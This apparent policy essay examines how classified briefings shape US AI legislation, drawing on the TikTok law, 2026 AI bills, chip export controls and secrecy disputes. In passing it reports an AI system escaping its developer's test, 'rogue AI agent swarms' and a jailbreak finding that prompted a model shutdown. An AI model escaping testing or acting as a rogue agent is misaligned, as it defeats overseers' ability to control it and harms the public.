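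A member who dislikes a conclusion can also misuse these questions by repeatedly demanding another source or review, and some threats need a quick response. How much evidence a member should require depends on how much harm the decision would do if the claim were wrong. A 30% chance of an attack on hospitals may justify paying for better defences, but it would be a poor reason to start a war.

### A constructed example

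Suppose an official told a committee the following. The sentence is constructed for illustration and does not come from any real briefing:

> "We assess with moderate confidence that China will likely field a model of this class within six months."

On the agencies' standard scale, "likely" leaves a 20% to 45% chance that the event will not happen. The sentence also breaks their rule against mixing a probability with a confidence level. A member can still conclude that the agency thinks the event is more likely than not and that its evidence has gaps.

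A member can't conclude that anyone has seen such a model, or even that one is in training. "Field" could mean that a company puts a model on sale, that it finishes one without releasing it, or that the Chinese army starts using it. "Model of this class" could mean equal scores on general tests or equal skill at hacking a power company. "We" might refer to one agency or all of them, and "China" to one start-up or the state. The six months could start on the day of the briefing or on the date of an assessment written in the summer.

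The member should also compare the sentence with public estimates of the gap, which are about three months on general tests and six to seven months in hacking. If "this class" means the general ability of the best American model on sale that day, the public trend alone would suggest that a Chinese model will match it well within six months, and the secret evidence may have added nothing. If it means hacking ability, the trend would suggest a slightly later date than the official gave, and the member should ask what the agency knows that outsiders don't. If it means an American model still inside the company, the public estimates are a poor guide until the member learns how long the company expects to hold the model back.

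An official from the department that runs export controls may gain from making China look close to matching US AI, and so may a company that wants fewer rules at home. A press release saying "China six months from matching US AI" would leave out the assessment's probability, confidence level and definition. A cleared tester from CAISI could check the comparison with released models, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so someone outside the department should check it too if Commerce wrote the assessment.

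Officials could give the committee something better without revealing a source. Here is a version of the same assessment, also constructed:

> "We tested three released Chinese models and have one second-hand report about an unreleased model. We estimate a 65% chance that a Chinese company will release a model by 5 June 2027 that succeeds in our network-attack test as often as the best American model on sale today. One agency puts the chance at 40% because it doubts the report. We would lower our estimate if no Chinese company began a large training run by February."

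A member who heard this could still doubt the 65%, but would know what to check in February and June. One failed forecast would prove little, since a forecast with a 65% chance of being right should fail about a third of the time. A record of several would be more informative. If an agency gave ten independent events a 70% chance each, and those estimates were sound, three or fewer would happen only about 1% of the time. Forecasts about AI are rarely independent, since one export rule or technical advance can upset all of them, so a committee should treat the 1% as a rough guide.

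### Where AI differs from missiles

Missile forces take up space and are slow to build. According to the September 1961 estimate, even the simpler Soviet launch complexes had taken about two years to construct, so an analyst with enough photographs could count them and put an upper limit on how fast the number might grow. An AI model is a set of files, so someone who steals the weights can copy them overnight without a satellite detecting it. Photographs of data centres can indicate how many copies a country could run at once, but one copy of a stolen model could be enough for a serious cyberattack. The absence of visible construction is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for missiles, particularly if the claim is about theft.

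During the missile gap debate in 1960, no senator could buy a Soviet missile and test it, but today anyone with the hardware can download and test a Chinese open-weight model. Members can ask an independent tester to repeat part of a secret assessment and then ask officials to explain any difference. The test results can mislead, because a company can inflate its scores, much as Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force, or hide strength, as Moonshot did when it weakened its model's hacking skill before publishing the weights. Outsiders also can't test a model that stays secret.

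AI assessments also go out of date much faster. US agencies took four years to resolve the missile gap, from the Soviet test of August 1957 to the estimate of September 1961. Frontier AI has gone through many generations in the same length of time, so a committee that waited four years for certainty would be settling a dispute about obsolete models. Every AI assessment should carry the date of its newest evidence and a date after which members should stop quoting it. Three months would be reasonable for a claim about the gap between models, and a year or more for one about chip factories.

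The speed does make briefers easier to hold to account. Many of the senators who argued about Soviet missiles in 1958 had to wait until a new president was in office to find out who was right. A forecast that China will match a certain model within six months can be checked well within a two-year Congress. A committee's staff could keep a classified list of these forecasts, with the probability, the exact test and the deadline for each, and record what happened. After a year or so, the record would give members a better reason to trust or doubt briefers than their rank or manner.

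## How secret briefings feed into public laws

On 7 March 2024, members of a House committee heard classified evidence about TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Later that day they voted 50–0 for a bill to force the app's sale, and the bill became law within seven weeks. No AI briefing has been followed by a law so quickly. But the TikTok session probably mattered less than its timing suggests, because Congress and two presidents had been trying to act against the app for years.

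A briefing can put a subject on the agenda, change a bill's text, speed up its passage, win votes for it, or supply evidence that a court later examines. TikTok is a rare case with a public record of each of these effects.

### The TikTok law

President Trump tried to restrict TikTok by executive order in August 2020, but federal courts blocked him. ByteDance spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with the government, but officials judged it inadequate. In March 2023 the House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, at an open hearing. The committee's own history of the law, *TikTok on the Clock*, describes nearly a year of bipartisan work before members introduced the bill on 5 March 2024. The White House said it had helped develop the text. The classified sessions therefore did not put TikTok on the agenda and probably had little effect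 on the bill's basic design.

A classified briefing from intelligence and law enforcement officials led a House committee to fast-track the TikTok divestiture bill the following week, according to Roll Call's *House panel votes for TikTok divestiture, curtailed data brokering* (2024). Members voted about 48 hours after the bill was introduced, straight after a second classified session. The Hill's *House panel unanimously advances bipartisan bill that could ban TikTok* reported that Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, supported the bill but worried about "how rushed this process has been".

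Pallone said the briefers had also covered the constitutional problems of naming a particular company in a law. That advice may have been as useful as the intelligence, since TikTok was bound to sue. He also raised the threat of foreign adversaries buying Americans' data from brokers. The committee voted 50–0 that day for a second bill to stop such sales. Lori Trahan, who later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act on AI, pointed out that a broker could sell data to a middleman abroad, who could resell it to China.

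According to the committee's history, the classified hearing "made clear" the danger and the need to act, but supporters could argue the case publicly from unclassified evidence. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Members Lead on Protecting Americans’ Data and National Security* (2024), Representative Bob Latta recalled asking Chew at the 2023 hearing whether anyone in China could see American users' data. Chew had conceded that it was possible.

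*How a possible TikTok ban could play out in Congress* (Siegel, Scott and colleagues, 2024) reported that officials from the FBI, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence briefed House members on 12 March. The House passed the TikTok bill the next day by 352 votes to 65, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. That meant 278 of the 417 votes cast, so the bill would have failed only if at least 75 of its supporters had voted no. It seems unlikely that one afternoon's briefing persuaded that many members, though it may have helped some to keep supporting the bill while TikTok users were flooding their offices with calls.

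The briefing did not persuade some members. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, said his opinion "has not changed at all", and that he had seen nothing to convince him TikTok was a national security threat. Sara Jacobs, also a California Democrat, said that nothing in the session was "unique to TikTok", according to Fortune (2024). Jacobs's objection is more useful because it addresses the remedy. If every social media company collects the same data, evidence of collection does not explain why Congress should single out one of them. Supporters answered that Chinese law, which is public, can compel ByteDance to hand the data over.

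In April, congressional leaders put the measure into a package with military aid for Ukraine and Israel. The Senate passed the package 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it on 24 April. The Senate vote is a poor measure of what senators thought of the evidence on TikTok, because many of them wanted the aid. The revised text also gave ByteDance 270 days to sell instead of about six months.

### The Supreme Court and the secret evidence

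In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated their right to free speech. The government gave the courts classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. On 17 January 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law and said in a footnote that it had relied on the public record "without reference to the classified evidence". Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not relied on that evidence. He said secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns", because people should normally have a chance to show that the evidence against them is untrue.

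The public record was enough largely because Congress had compiled a good one. Although the Act has no findings section, the House committee's report described what Chinese law requires of companies and, drawing partly on press reports, what data TikTok collects. It also listed five years of government action on the subject. The justices noted that no legislator seemed to have disputed the risk from data collection.

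The Court asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and it gave the government's judgement on national security "substantial respect". The government therefore did not have to prove that China had already taken American users' data through TikTok. A less deferential court might have needed the secret evidence. The Court upheld the law because of the risk to users' data. The government had also argued that China could secretly alter what Americans see on TikTok, but this was harder to support from public sources and raised more serious free speech problems. The justices did not rule on whether that argument would have been sufficient.

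A company might challenge a law restricting the release of an AI model, and some developers already argue that publishing model weights is a form of speech. If a committee heard its reasons for the law only in classified briefings and published none of them, the government might have to defend the law with evidence that judges were reluctant to read. The committee would do better to build a public case from published tests and company incident reports while it drafts the bill. The Supreme Court warned that its TikTok ruling was narrow, so judges might not defer to Congress as readily on AI.

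### What became of enforcement

The deadline for selling TikTok was 19 January 2025, Biden's last full day in office. Biden said he would not enforce it, and Donald Trump had promised a deal to save the app (Fitzhenry, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*, 2025). TikTok went dark in the United States but soon returned, according to the law firm Wiggin's newsletter, *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

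On 20 January Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days, and he extended the order several times. The Act allows one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certifies to Congress that a sale is making progress. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American and allied investors took over the US business. ByteDance kept just under 20% and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company. Critics doubted that this satisfied the Act, which bars the two companies from cooperating to operate such an algorithm.

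Congress moved the bill through committee in two days because the danger was urgent, but the app stayed in Chinese hands for a year after the deadline. The delay means that a classified briefing that persuades Congress may not bind the president who has to carry out the law, even though the agencies that gave the briefing work for him. It is not evidence that the briefers were wrong.

### The Senate roadmap and what came of it

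Senators received a classified briefing on AI in July 2023, when they had no bill to vote on. The four senators in the working group took another ten months to publish a list of proposals. With TikTok, by contrast, a bill was almost ready when officials gave the classified briefing.

The senators' roadmap of May 2024 contained no legislative text. They asked Congress to gradually raise funding for AI research outside defence to at least $32 billion a year, and left committees to write bills on most other subjects. They presented the roadmap as the product of the all-senators briefings and the nine Insight Forums. The classified session may have influenced some of the passages on national security, but outsiders can't tell which ones, and the forum on national security covered many of the same subjects without classified information.

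A few of the proposals became law in some form:

- The roadmap supported considering legislation on intimate images that people share without consent, including deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made publishing them a crime and required platforms to remove them. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, and teenage victims campaigned for it in public.
- The roadmap asked committees to define artificial general intelligence and assess its risks. The Pentagon steering committee that Congress required in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 does part of this.

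The first owes little to the roadmap, because the campaign for it was advancing independently. The second is closer to what the roadmap proposed, but it covers only the military. Congress did not come near $32 billion in its budgets for 2025 or 2026. The roadmap also proposed a framework for deciding when a model is so dangerous that the government should classify it, much as it does nuclear weapon designs. The 2026 executive order made the test for a covered frontier model secret but left the models themselves in private hands.

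No comprehensive act followed, partly because the working group never tried to write one. Schumer had told senators that the committees would lead. Most Senate legislation also needs 60 votes, so either party can usually stop it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved several AI bills in July 2024, but the full Senate did not pass them before the election, and Republicans took over the chamber in January 2025. The debate then shifted to whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

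A second classified briefing in 2024 might have made some senators more worried, but it would not have settled whether to license developers or whether California could write its own rules, because none of these obstacles was a disagreement about secret facts.

### The AI bills of 2026

By December 2026, Congress had several serious proposals on dangerous AI but had passed none of them. Sponsors mostly justified the proposals with publicly reported events.

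| Proposal | Last known status | What supporters cite |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's pause on AI development | No timetable for a vote, September | Public warnings by AI researchers |
| Senate Commerce safety bill | Talks stalled, late September | Catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee, September | A model's escape from testing |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Sponsors asking for a vote, September | Public hacking incidents |
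| Three chip export bills | In the House's final defence bill, 9 December | China's access to advanced chips |

Sanders's legislation came more than a month before his private briefing; Curi linked to a report on it from August. Sanders's invitation cited a viral post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and suggested a pause. In this case, public evidence led to a closed-door briefing, which Sanders then used to win support for his existing bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that by mid-September, senators said neither his proposal nor two others were advancing.

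The bipartisan Senate bill seemed much closer to passing. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026). Negotiators also wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies, a government power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

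In *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Rozen (2026) linked the growing alarm to Coxon's resignation, not to anything senators had heard in secret. Everett and Gold reported that the talks then stalled, and there is no public sign that senators had introduced a bill by early December.

Representative Jay Obernolte's federal framework has the clearest connection to briefings, but the connection is weak. In April, Axios reported that Andrew Garbarino, the House Homeland Security chair, had been holding private roundtables with technology executives and discussing the work with Obernolte. The report came within days of the classified company briefings to Garbarino's staff. But Obernolte was already putting forward a bill that week, so the briefings came too late to shape his first version.

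In June, Rep. Jay Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, and asked experts and the public for comments, according to ArcaMax. They introduced the part on frontier models in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management plens, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, includes statements from all six sponsors, none of which mentions a briefing. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the text. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to the AI system that had escaped its developer's test that week, and said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". LegiScan's *FRONTIER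 Act* (2026) showed the bill still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also used the summer's incidents to press for a vote on their bill, which would create a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). However, they had introduced the bill in September 2025, before the incidents that made it more urgent.

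Sponsors may cite public events for reasons unrelated to where they got their ideas. A member can't quote a classified briefing in a press release, so not mentioning one is weak evidence that secret material played no part. But if secret material had played a large part, some sponsors would probably have said that they had seen alarming things they could not discuss, as the TikTok committee did.

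All these bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass them first. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any that expire.

### Chip export bills and the Nvidia hearing

The three proposals with the best chance of becoming law in December 2026 are about selling chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act would bar American companies for at least 18 months from selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require advanced chips to be able to confirm their location, a more specific version of an idea in the 2024 roadmap. The MATCH Act is aimed at chipmaking equipment.

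Lawmakers had been trying to get all three into the annual defence bill since at least July, when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described China's objections. A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, had failed in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, even though members of Congress had been hearing about Chinese chip smuggling and military ambitions for years, in public and in secret.

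According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), senators of both parties asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at an open Senate hearing in early December whether he had knowingly helped advanced chips reach China. Huang also testified behind closed doors, but the newspaper attributes the new support for export controls to the public hearing and the criticism around it.

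Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the bills before he opened the hearing. His approval allowed negotiators to put them in the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that this was the first time he had signalled support. He may have been reacting to the allegations that led to the hearing, or to months of lobbying by colleagues. The hearing probably helped to keep the bills in the package, but it can't have been the reason he let them in, unless he did so because he knew it was coming.

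On 9 December Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. The chip measures were not yet law.

### How secret material enters a public bill

Congress can put the conclusion of a briefing into a bill without revealing the evidence. The simplest way is a *finding*, a statement in the bill or a committee report of what Congress believes to be true. Suppose a bill said, "Congress finds that foreign governments have attempted to steal the weights of American frontier models." The public would learn the conclusion, and a court could take note of it, but nobody without access to the evidence could check it. Committee staff usually have to agree on the wording with the agencies that own the information. A careful committee would pair each finding with at least one public source.

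Reporting duties bring secrets in after a law passes, through classified annexes like the ones in Harrigan's proposed reports on Chinese military AI.

A bill can also have a secret attachment. The public text of the annual intelligence authorisation act refers to a classified schedule of what each spy agency may spend, and the amounts in it have the force of law. Committees also write a classified annex with explanations and instructions, for example that an agency should collect more intelligence on a certain foreign laboratory. The annex is normally not binding law, but agencies tend to follow it because the same committees will review their budgets the next year.

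In 2026 the intelligence act was part of the defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a version printed at 5:30 p.m. on 8 December, has nine divisions, and the intelligence act is the sixth. The bill also covers water projects and forest management. A representative who wanted to know what the classified annex had to do with AI would have to find time to read it in a secure room during the few days before the vote. Judging by how few senators read the Iraq estimate, most representatives probably won't.

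Congress can reasonably put spending and collection priorities in a classified annex, because it has to control secret spending somehow, and publishing a budget line for spying on a Chinese laboratory would alert the laboratory. Annexes are much harder to justify for rules that companies must follow, which belong in the public text. If Congress used an annex to order the NSA to change its threshold for a covered frontier model, a developer might face new demands under a provision it could not read, and most legislators would not know they had voted for it.

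### Why state legislators usually act without it

States have passed many more AI laws than Congress has. State legislators almost never hear classified evidence before passing them, because their office does not give them access to it. A federal agency would have to sponsor a clearance and accept that the legislator had a need to know. A 2010 executive order set up a programme for sharing classified information with state and local officials, and it gives governors access without a background check. Agencies use the programme mostly for people such as police and emergency managers. Access normally stops at the Secret level, which would exclude much of the intelligence on Chinese laboratories. Few state capitols have anywhere to hold a classified briefing.

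A state legislator who did get a briefing would have trouble using it. They could not explain the evidence to colleagues without security clearances, and state open-meeting rules often require committees to debate bills in public.

States have had to base their AI laws on public evidence because they lack secret information. After California's governor vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice, and they published a report in June 2025. The legislature then passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency office. Those incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so California now has some restricted AI evidence that it can get without federal permission.

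Lack of access to intelligence matters little when states write laws about audits or safety plans, since companies and outside testers hold the relevant facts. It would matter more if a state tried to judge how a rule would affect competition with China. This is a reason to leave export controls and similar questions to Congress, which already handles them.

Federal lawmakers are considering whether to override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would replace them with a uniform national standard on catastrophic risk, and the Senate negotiators had a similar plan. The companies argue that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. But if members of Congress said they had secret reasons for an override, state officials would have no way to answer them. ARI, an advocacy group, and other organisations urged the Senate in a letter (ARI, 2026) to set a minimum standard and let states go further. They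 also complained that lawmakers lack "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. If that is right, members of Congress have less of an advantage over state legislators than their clearances suggest.

### Which way the race with China pushes

The belief that the United States is in a race with China leads people to at least three different conclusions. President Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson use it to argue for less regulation. Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, and he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, as Solender reported.

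Others think the race is a reason for more regulation. Houchin argued that safeguards and innovation are both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries", and the five senators who wrote to the administration in August made a similar case. A model gives little advantage if its maker loses control of it or a spy can copy its weights. This argument is strongest for security rules, such as those that protect weights from theft, because they both help in the race and reduce danger.

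A third group wants to slow China down instead. It includes Democrats as well as Republicans such as Jim Banks, who leads the AI Overwatch Act in the Senate. Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference during Xi's visit in September to press Trump about export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Huang has long wanted looser controls, and Chan makes a more disinterested argument for the same position, warning that export controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking.

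So far Congress has mostly acted on the third view. The TikTok law, the GAIN AI Act and the chip bills all target Chinese companies or sales to China. They are easier to pass because the costs fall on a few firms and because supporters and opponents of regulation, who disagree about rules for American developers, can both vote for them.

Secrecy probably strengthens the tendency to respond with measures aimed at China. Intelligence agencies collect on foreign countries, so a classified briefing contains more about a Chinese laboratory than an American one. Secrecy may also help opponents of regulation end an argument, since colleagues who have not seen the evidence can't easily dispute that China is about to catch up. But the White House that controlled the briefings in 2025 also opposed the GAIN AI Act, and Congress still took up the idea again in 2026. Officials who tell members that China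 is close behind can't count on them to choose the administration's preferred remedy.

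## What to keep secret and what to publish

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners of the country's most sensitive networks to upgrade their encryption immediately, because AI companies had privately reported discoveries that put existing systems at risk. The agency did not name the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Officials had been discussing the subject with the companies since the summer. Most of their reasons for keeping quiet and for speaking also apply to what Congress hears about AI in a SCIF.

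### The case for secrecy

Officials' most common reason for secrecy is to protect the people and methods that produce intelligence. They can often publish a conclusion without revealing how they learned it, unless it is so specific that only a few people could have supplied it. For example, if officials announced that a Chinese company's unreleased model could break into American power companies, the developer would ask which of its employees knew, and might find the one who talked. The need to protect sources has little bearing on American models, because most of the evidence about them comes from the developers' own tests.

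Publishing can also help attackers. A detailed account of how a model got into a hospital's network is a set of instructions, but hospital staff can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. Security researchers usually report ordinary software flaws to the manufacturer privately, set a deadline (often 90 days) and publish afterwards. A weakness in an encryption method is harder to handle this way because replacing the method can take years. That justifies keeping the details of the attack secret for longer, but it is also a reason to tell people early that they need to switch.

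Even a bare announcement that an attack exists lets a foreign laboratory know that the search for it is worth funding. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) pointed out in their joint statement of 5 December that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

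Governments also want rivals to be unsure how much they know. If Chinese officials learned that Americans had badly underestimated a Chinese model, they could encourage the mistake. Secrecy matters less when a rival can work out the information anyway. If the NSA published its secret threshold for a covered frontier model, a Chinese laboratory would probably learn little about American hacking abilities that it couldn't learn by testing released American models. Keeping the threshold secret most affects American developers and legislators.

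Finally, officials worry about panic. A bank run could do real harm even if the banks' encryption still worked. However, a long silence leaves room for rumours, and people who hear a vague warning may panic without knowing what to do. A warning with clear instructions is less likely to cause panic.

### The case for disclosure

Fewer people can find the errors in a secret document. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let government agencies decrypt private communications when authorised. Five outside experts studied its secret cipher at the government's invitation and found no significant risk. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who was not on that panel, then found a serious flaw in the mechanism meant to guarantee the government's access. The administration eventually dropped the chip (Castro, 2026, *The Government Should Not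 Restrict AI Encryption Research*). Cleared reviewers can catch errors too, but someone has to choose them and decide what they examine.

Secrecy also prevents voters from judging a policy. Defenders of secrecy reply that voters delegate such judgements to their representatives, as they do with the design of nuclear weapons. That is reasonable if the representatives have the facts. On AI, most members lack the committee seats and cleared staff needed to get those facts, so voters would be delegating to a few committees and the executive branch.

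A senator who votes to license AI developers solely because of a secret test can only tell constituents that they would agree if they had seen it. Often, senators can also cite public evidence for such a vote, as supporters of the TikTok law did. The Supreme Court upheld that law without using the secret evidence. Justifying a vote to the public is harder if the government holds the only evidence, which may be true of some tests on unreleased models.

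Secrecy can also protect whoever made a mistake or did something improper. Castro gives the example of a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, which the NSA had secretly influenced. Edward Snowden's leaks exposed this in 2013, and the standards agency, NIST, withdrew the algorithm. The rules forbid officials to classify information to hide an error, and the intelligence committees can investigate if they suspect it, but they first need some reason to suspect it. A company can benefit as well. If one of its models escapes a test, it may prefer to explain this in a classified briefing, because the people who attend can't repeat what they hear. (Disclosure can be self-serving too, since officials usually choose what to release.)

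### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours. The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. According to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*, the five senators who wrote to the administration in August said the concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding".

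The company and the department negotiated in private for 18 days. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration.

If the concern was a jailbreak, officials had a good reason to keep the exact method secret, because it might also work on other companies' models. But without revealing the method, they could have announced on the first day that they had found a jailbreak, what kind of help it unlocked, and what Anthropic had to do to get its models back online.

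Without that information, outsiders couldn't judge whether the order was proportionate. Jailbreaks are common, and one sometimes worked even on the American models in CAISI's 2025 tests, so a narrow jailbreak seems a weak reason to make two leading models unavailable worldwide. But officials may have feared something worse at first, or the jailbreak may have unlocked unusually dangerous help. The reversal doesn't settle the question either, since it could mean that Anthropic had fixed a serious problem or that officials had overestimated a small one.

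The senators complained that one Chinese AI company's share price nearly doubled while the controls were in force. Share prices move for many reasons, so this doesn't show that customers switched to Chinese models. Their argument about uncertainty is better, because a hospital or bank that loses a model without explanation can't estimate when it might happen again and may choose a less capable model it can count on. The senators also argued that an administration using powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress "fully apprised". The offices they wrote to did not immediately respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

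In this case, secrecy was justified for the technique and probably for little else.

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the Anthropic order, is an example of a policy with public and secret parts. The public part covers which agencies are responsible for testing and how early a company may offer its model. The NSA's test for a covered frontier model is classified.

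The administration did not divide the voluntary framework this way. It finalised the framework in August, but CBS News in September and Gold in October found it still unpublished. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

The administration's reason for this, if it gave one, is unclear. One plausible reason is that a developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold for review. Companies might also be less willing to take part if competitors could read the terms they had accepted. These are reasons to withhold test questions, scores and individual agreements, but officials could safely publish how long a review lasts, who may handle a company's model, how the company can object to a finding, and what happens if it refuses to take part.

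It is also unclear whether the framework is classified, since officials can decline to publish an unclassified document. A member who wants to read it should first ask whether it is. If it is classified, the member may need to read it in a SCIF. If it isn't, a committee that obtains a copy can probably publish it. The 2009 classification order requires officials to mark the level of each portion of a classified document, so they should be able to say fairly quickly which paragraphs are classified.

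Without the text, legislators also can't tell how voluntary the framework is in practice. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Axios could not establish why the administration kept the arrangement secret.

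This account comes from one journalist, who doesn't identify the models or the sources. It is consistent with what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, although the Commerce Department issued that order. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA denied it was slowing AI. Both accounts could be true, because an agency can delay a few models without slowing the whole field.

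The NSA could clear up much of this by publishing three figures each year: how many models it reviewed, how many it asked companies to change or delay, and the average length of the delay. Only a few companies build models this advanced, so monthly figures might reveal which company had been asked to change or delay a model. Annual totals would be much harder to trace to one company. The committees could receive the details in secret.

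### The encryption findings

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the encryption in use relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. A powerful quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST has been publishing "post-quantum" standards since 2024, based on different mathematics. In 2026 AI models found weaknesses in some of the older methods, earlier than most people had expected. The public learned about this in stages:

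- Summer: Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to VandeHei. The administration asked them to pause this work.
- October and November: Anthropic paused its research in October, and Google's came almost to a standstill in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed people.
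- 30 November: Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said it was impractical.
- 2 December: The NSA issued its warning. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publicly supported it.
- 5 December: Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had separately found the weaknesses behind the warning. They said that these were no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.
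- 6 December: Reuters reported that the NSA was considering restrictions on AI research into cryptography.

The companies' statement does not give exact discovery dates, so it is unclear how long officials knew about the specific weaknesses before warning the public. In the summer, the companies may have been describing rapid progress and not yet a finished result.

Officials sent conflicting messages on 2 December. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

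A spy who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them in a few years. That is serious for a government that must keep secrets for many years, but it doesn't put anyone's bank account at immediate risk. Sabin reported that the NSA had warned about this kind of collection, but ordinary readers had to work out the explanation for themselves.

Anthropic's announcement two days earlier made the confusion worse, because it concerned post-quantum standards and the NSA was now telling everyone to move quickly to post-quantum encryption. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in use. Sabin noted that the agency did not say whether these discoveries went beyond what was already public. A reader could reasonably have concluded that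 the government was recommending a method AI had just weakened. The companies corrected this on 5 December by saying the two sets of findings were unrelated. The NSA could have said so in its first notice without naming an algorithm.

Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), whose title comes from a US official's attempt to calm people down. The joint statement calmed the market only briefly. The Rupture Brief reported that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin depends on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove who authorised a payment, and the companies did not say whether their findings affected it.

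The episode is mixed evidence for the argument about panic. Officials kept the secret for months without alarming anyone, and the alarm grew once rumours and partial warnings appeared. If they had named the algorithm, people who relied on other methods might have relaxed. But anything that relied on the named one could have lost far more value, and attackers would have known which algorithm to target. Withholding the name and the method therefore seems right, at least until the most important systems have switched, but the contradictory wording added no protection.

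The proposed restrictions on research are harder to defend. According to Geo News, the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and to demand a first look at important findings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions because code-breaking is a "huge national security issue". Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, replied that foreign companies would do the same research and that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math".

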